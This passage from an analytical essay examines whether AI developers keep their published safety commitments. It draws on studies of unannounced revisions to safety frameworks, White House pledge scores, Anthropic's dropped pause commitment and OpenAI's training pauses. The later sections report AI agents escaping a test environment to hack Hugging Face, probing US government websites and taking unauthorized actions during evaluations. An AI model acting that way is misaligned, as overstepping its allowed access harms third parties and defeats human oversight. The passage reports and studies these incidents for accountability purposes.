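Other work suggests that the pattern is widespread. *Doing versus saying*, a study of large global firms, found that responsible AI practices were unevenly spread and that only a small minority of firms used them extensively. That is closer to policy-practice decoupling. *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Horneber, 2025) reviewed earlier research and concluded that both kinds of decoupling help explain weak implementation. It also found that practitioners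 can be custodians who hold change back as well as entrepreneurs who push for it. Interviews with ethics staff are likely to miss the custodians, because people who volunteer to talk about this work tend to be trying to change something.

### Counting the word "ethics"

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied only what OpenAI says, using 424 articles it published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. The 2024 articles mentioned ethics seven times and safety 687 times.

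Wilfley and colleagues argue that talk of safety and risk has displaced questions of justice, and they conclude that there is significant ethics washing. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because a change in vocabulary is not ethics washing by itself and they did not examine OpenAI's practice. Such a change can still influence whom a company hires and which harms it looks for.

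Word counts can also mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times in the 2017 articles, but mostly as a technical term for the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions. An article about safety may also deal with bias or privacy without using the word "ethics". The counts do show that OpenAI's public commitments are now overwhelmingly about safety, so whether its words match its conduct depends mainly on how well it keeps those commitments.

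## Do AI developers keep their safety commitments?

### The White House pledges

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple signed in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers attack their models to find flaws, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

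The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 23%, because it lists Palantir's score as zero in one place and full marks in another. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, where the average was 92%, but many earned those points only because they make no audio or images.

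These scores cannot measure decoupling, because a company earned a point only if it had published evidence. A company could score zero for protecting its model weights well without disclosing it, or earn the point by publishing a security policy it ignores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without saying so, since only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Published evidence is part of a company's formal structure, so a company could score high either by keeping its commitments or by only appearing to keep them.

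The scores also have no baseline for what companies would have done without the commitments. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them. And Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company also did something that undermined those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

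One indicator closer to daily work is whether a company gives its trust and safety team adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection met it, by making safety assessments part of their pre-launch process. This result fits what ethics staff have told interviewers about their lack of authority.

The government's part in the arrangement may also have been symbolic. The White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but nobody set up a way to monitor the pledges or report the results to the public. The administration gets credit for acting on AI, the companies get credit for signing, and neither gains much by finding out whether the pledges were kept. Vague wording makes this easier, because it is hard to show that a company failed to "protect children" if nobody has defined success. In the administration's defense, the pledges were meant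 to last only until regulations covered the same issues. Even temporary pledges can have a deadline and a reporting requirement, though, and Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing.

### Changes that developers did not announce

Safety frameworks are more specific than the White House pledges, and developers revise them, so readers can compare what a company changed with what it said it changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) makes this comparison for seven developers, using 12 pairs of successive versions. For each change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of it.

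The study compares Meyer and Rowan's decoupling thesis with a rival explanation, structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. According to structural secrecy, nobody in a specialized organization sees the whole, so the people who write a changelog record the changes they had in mind and miss others. That gives no reason to expect them to miss loosened commitments more often than added ones. If decoupling is the explanation, an organization that displays its framework to win legitimacy should advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens.

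Eight of the revisions came with some account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to things like what a commitment covers, what triggers it or how strongly it binds. The companies announced 140 of these, did not announce 118, and partly announced 134, usually by naming the kind of commitment affected without saying how it had changed. The unannounced share is therefore 30% if partial announcements count as announcements, and 64% (252 of 392) if they do not. The stricter count gives the following breakdown.

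| Type of change | Changes | Not fully announced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 130 | 70% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 | 52% |
| Newly added | 151 | 94 | 62% |
| All | 392 | 252 | 64% |

Some notable changes were not announced. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research compared with 2020–2024 rates. The new version dropped both the figure and the dates, though the company announced that it had sharpened its thresholds. OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access. The next version replaced this promise with a clause that left outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentioned the change.

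The difference between 70% and 52% is in the direction decoupling predicts, and seven of the eight revisions show a difference in the same direction. By a standard test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the test assumes that all changes are independent, and changes made in the same revision are not.

Structural secrecy still explains a good deal. Companies failed to fully announce about half of the commitments they strengthened and 62% of those they added, though a company intent on display would surely have wanted people to notice them. The combined rate is 60% (122 of 205), only ten percentage points below the rate for weakened commitments. Much of the silence looks like careless record-keeping, with a smaller tendency to hide bad news. Zhu similarly attributes the vague, theme-by-theme changelogs to structural secrecy, and attributes the tendency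 to hide bad news to decoupling.

Across all 12 revisions, including four for which Elon Musk's xAI published no account, developers weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%). They also added 173 commitments, which Zhu counts separately. If those are included in the total, the share falls to 48%. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks got weaker overall, because dropping a promise to stop work and adding a promise to publish a document each count as one change.

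Zhu did the first round of coding with help from Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the seven developers. Language models also did the checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about the line between full and partial announcements, but their codes changed the overall rates by only a few points. Zhu also warns that silence does not show motive, since the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new measures. The study compares documents with other documents, so it shows how developers present their frameworks to outsiders but not whether their staff follow them.

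### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic explained at length the largest revision in Zhu's study. Its earlier policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February 24, 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. It still commits to keeping its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do, but many of the stricter ones have become recommendations for the whole industry.

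The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. According to a report from RAND, a research organization, nobody can yet protect model weights against the most capable state attackers.

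Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that the collective action problem is real but raise several objections. They argue that a pause would have credibly signaled danger, and that a report admitting high risk but justifying going ahead will not get the same reaction. Other developers modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them. And if only strong regulation can solve the problem, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

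Williams and Freund also explain why some people feel misled. A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. The commitment had always been conditional, but Anthropic let people believe it was binding. Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the revision more favorably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive duties.

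Anthropic's openly announced retreat is closer to recoupling than to decoupling, because Anthropic withdrew its promise, whereas a company that decouples leaves its promise in place. But instead of raising its practice to match its policy, Anthropic lowered the policy to match the practice it expected. By its own account, the situation that would have forced it to choose had not yet arisen. Meyer and Rowan thought that an organization that admits such a mismatch destroys its own legitimacy. Anthropic lost some trust but limited the damage with new promises, including a public roadmap, a fairly disciplined form of aspirational talk, with safety goals that it calls ambitious and will grade itself on.

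Closing a gap this way makes a company more honest without making its models any safer. Anthropic also did not fully disclose the retreat. Of the 86 material changes Zhu found in the revision, Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. One of the unannounced changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one.

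### Commitments that stopped or delayed work

Anthropic says its earlier safety policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it put into service in May 2025. If so, the policy changed what the company did, so it was not purely for show. The only evidence that Anthropic would have acted differently without the policy is its own account.

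OpenAI provides a clearer case of a company acting on a rule it wrote years earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. For cyberattacks, that level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It therefore paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

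Eleven days later OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the framework and an incident in July, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It is impossible to say whether the framework alone would have led to the pause.

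OpenAI wrote that the slowdown involved great cost and long engineering work, and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. But the slowdown was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products all continued.

Some people doubted that safety was the reason. Liu Xiaojie's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, collected comments from skeptics who asked what evidence would let outsiders verify that OpenAI had met its own standards. One suggested that laboratories might start citing safety to explain training runs that were going badly, since outsiders cannot tell the difference. That is a fair reason not to take the two-week pause on trust. It is a weaker objection to the August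 7 decision, because a company that says its model may be dangerous invites questions from regulators, though it also advertises the model's capabilities.

In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so the test is the company's own confidence. Judging by these few cases, developers stop work at least as readily after public incidents as after reaching written thresholds.

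Companies can also move thresholds as their models approach them. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework now that models were approaching or reaching the critical levels (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic had likewise restructured its policy before reaching the levels where the hardest duties began. Both companies had good reasons to revise, since they knew far more about the risks than when they wrote the first versions in 2023. Still, a commitment is easy to make while its conditions are remote, and these companies could rewrite theirs when keeping them became hard. OpenAI's leadership can also reject recommendations from the internal group that oversees its framework, although a board committee reviews such decisions.

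### Outside inspection

Lawmakers have begun to turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and to publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to record in a changelog how and why their framework changed, and to send a copy to the EU's AI Office within five business days. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks.

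These duties mostly concern paperwork. Zhu points out that a developer can justify a revision without listing what it changed, and proposes that the law require a list of every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. Companies failed to fully announce 60% of the changes in the three revisions completed before California's law took effect, and 67% in the five completed afterward. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by, but they show no sign of improvement. A full list would make the documents easier to check, but it would not show whether companies follow them.

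California's law regulates conduct in one respect, because the state can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. But someone must first find the failure, and the threat of a penalty gives developers a reason to promise less. This resembles Wijen's trade-off between enforcing a rule and achieving its purpose.

Under consumer-protection law, a regulator trying to show that a company deceived its customers about safety has to compare what the company told them with what it did, and can demand internal documents to do so. This works best on definite claims. A company that promised to encrypt its model weights and did not would be open to such a case, while one that fell short of a goal it had described as "not hard commitments", as Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap, would have a ready defense.

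Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. In one, a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Under the policy, this review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is close to a definition of ceremonial inspection. In the other, more searching review, outside experts receive a nearly complete version of the company's report on the risks of its models, assess the reasoning and publish their disagreements. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

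That freedom matters a good deal, but Anthropic chooses the reviewers, excluding anyone with a financial stake in the company. It must hold the review only when a report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and omits information that an outside researcher would need. In February 2026 none of its models met the first condition, although the company was already running trials of the process. Even a full review starts from Anthropic's written account of its safeguards, so it tests the company's argument more directly than its safety work.

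Evaluators who publish without a developer's approval can examine models' behavior directly. According to Condon, Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in September that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed it. A month earlier, according to Liu, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized actions on the internet during a routine evaluation. Neither finding depended on a company's description of its own safeguards, but both concern what the models did. To learn whether a developer's staff followed the framework before a training run or a release, an evaluator would also need the company's internal records and permission to publish their contents.
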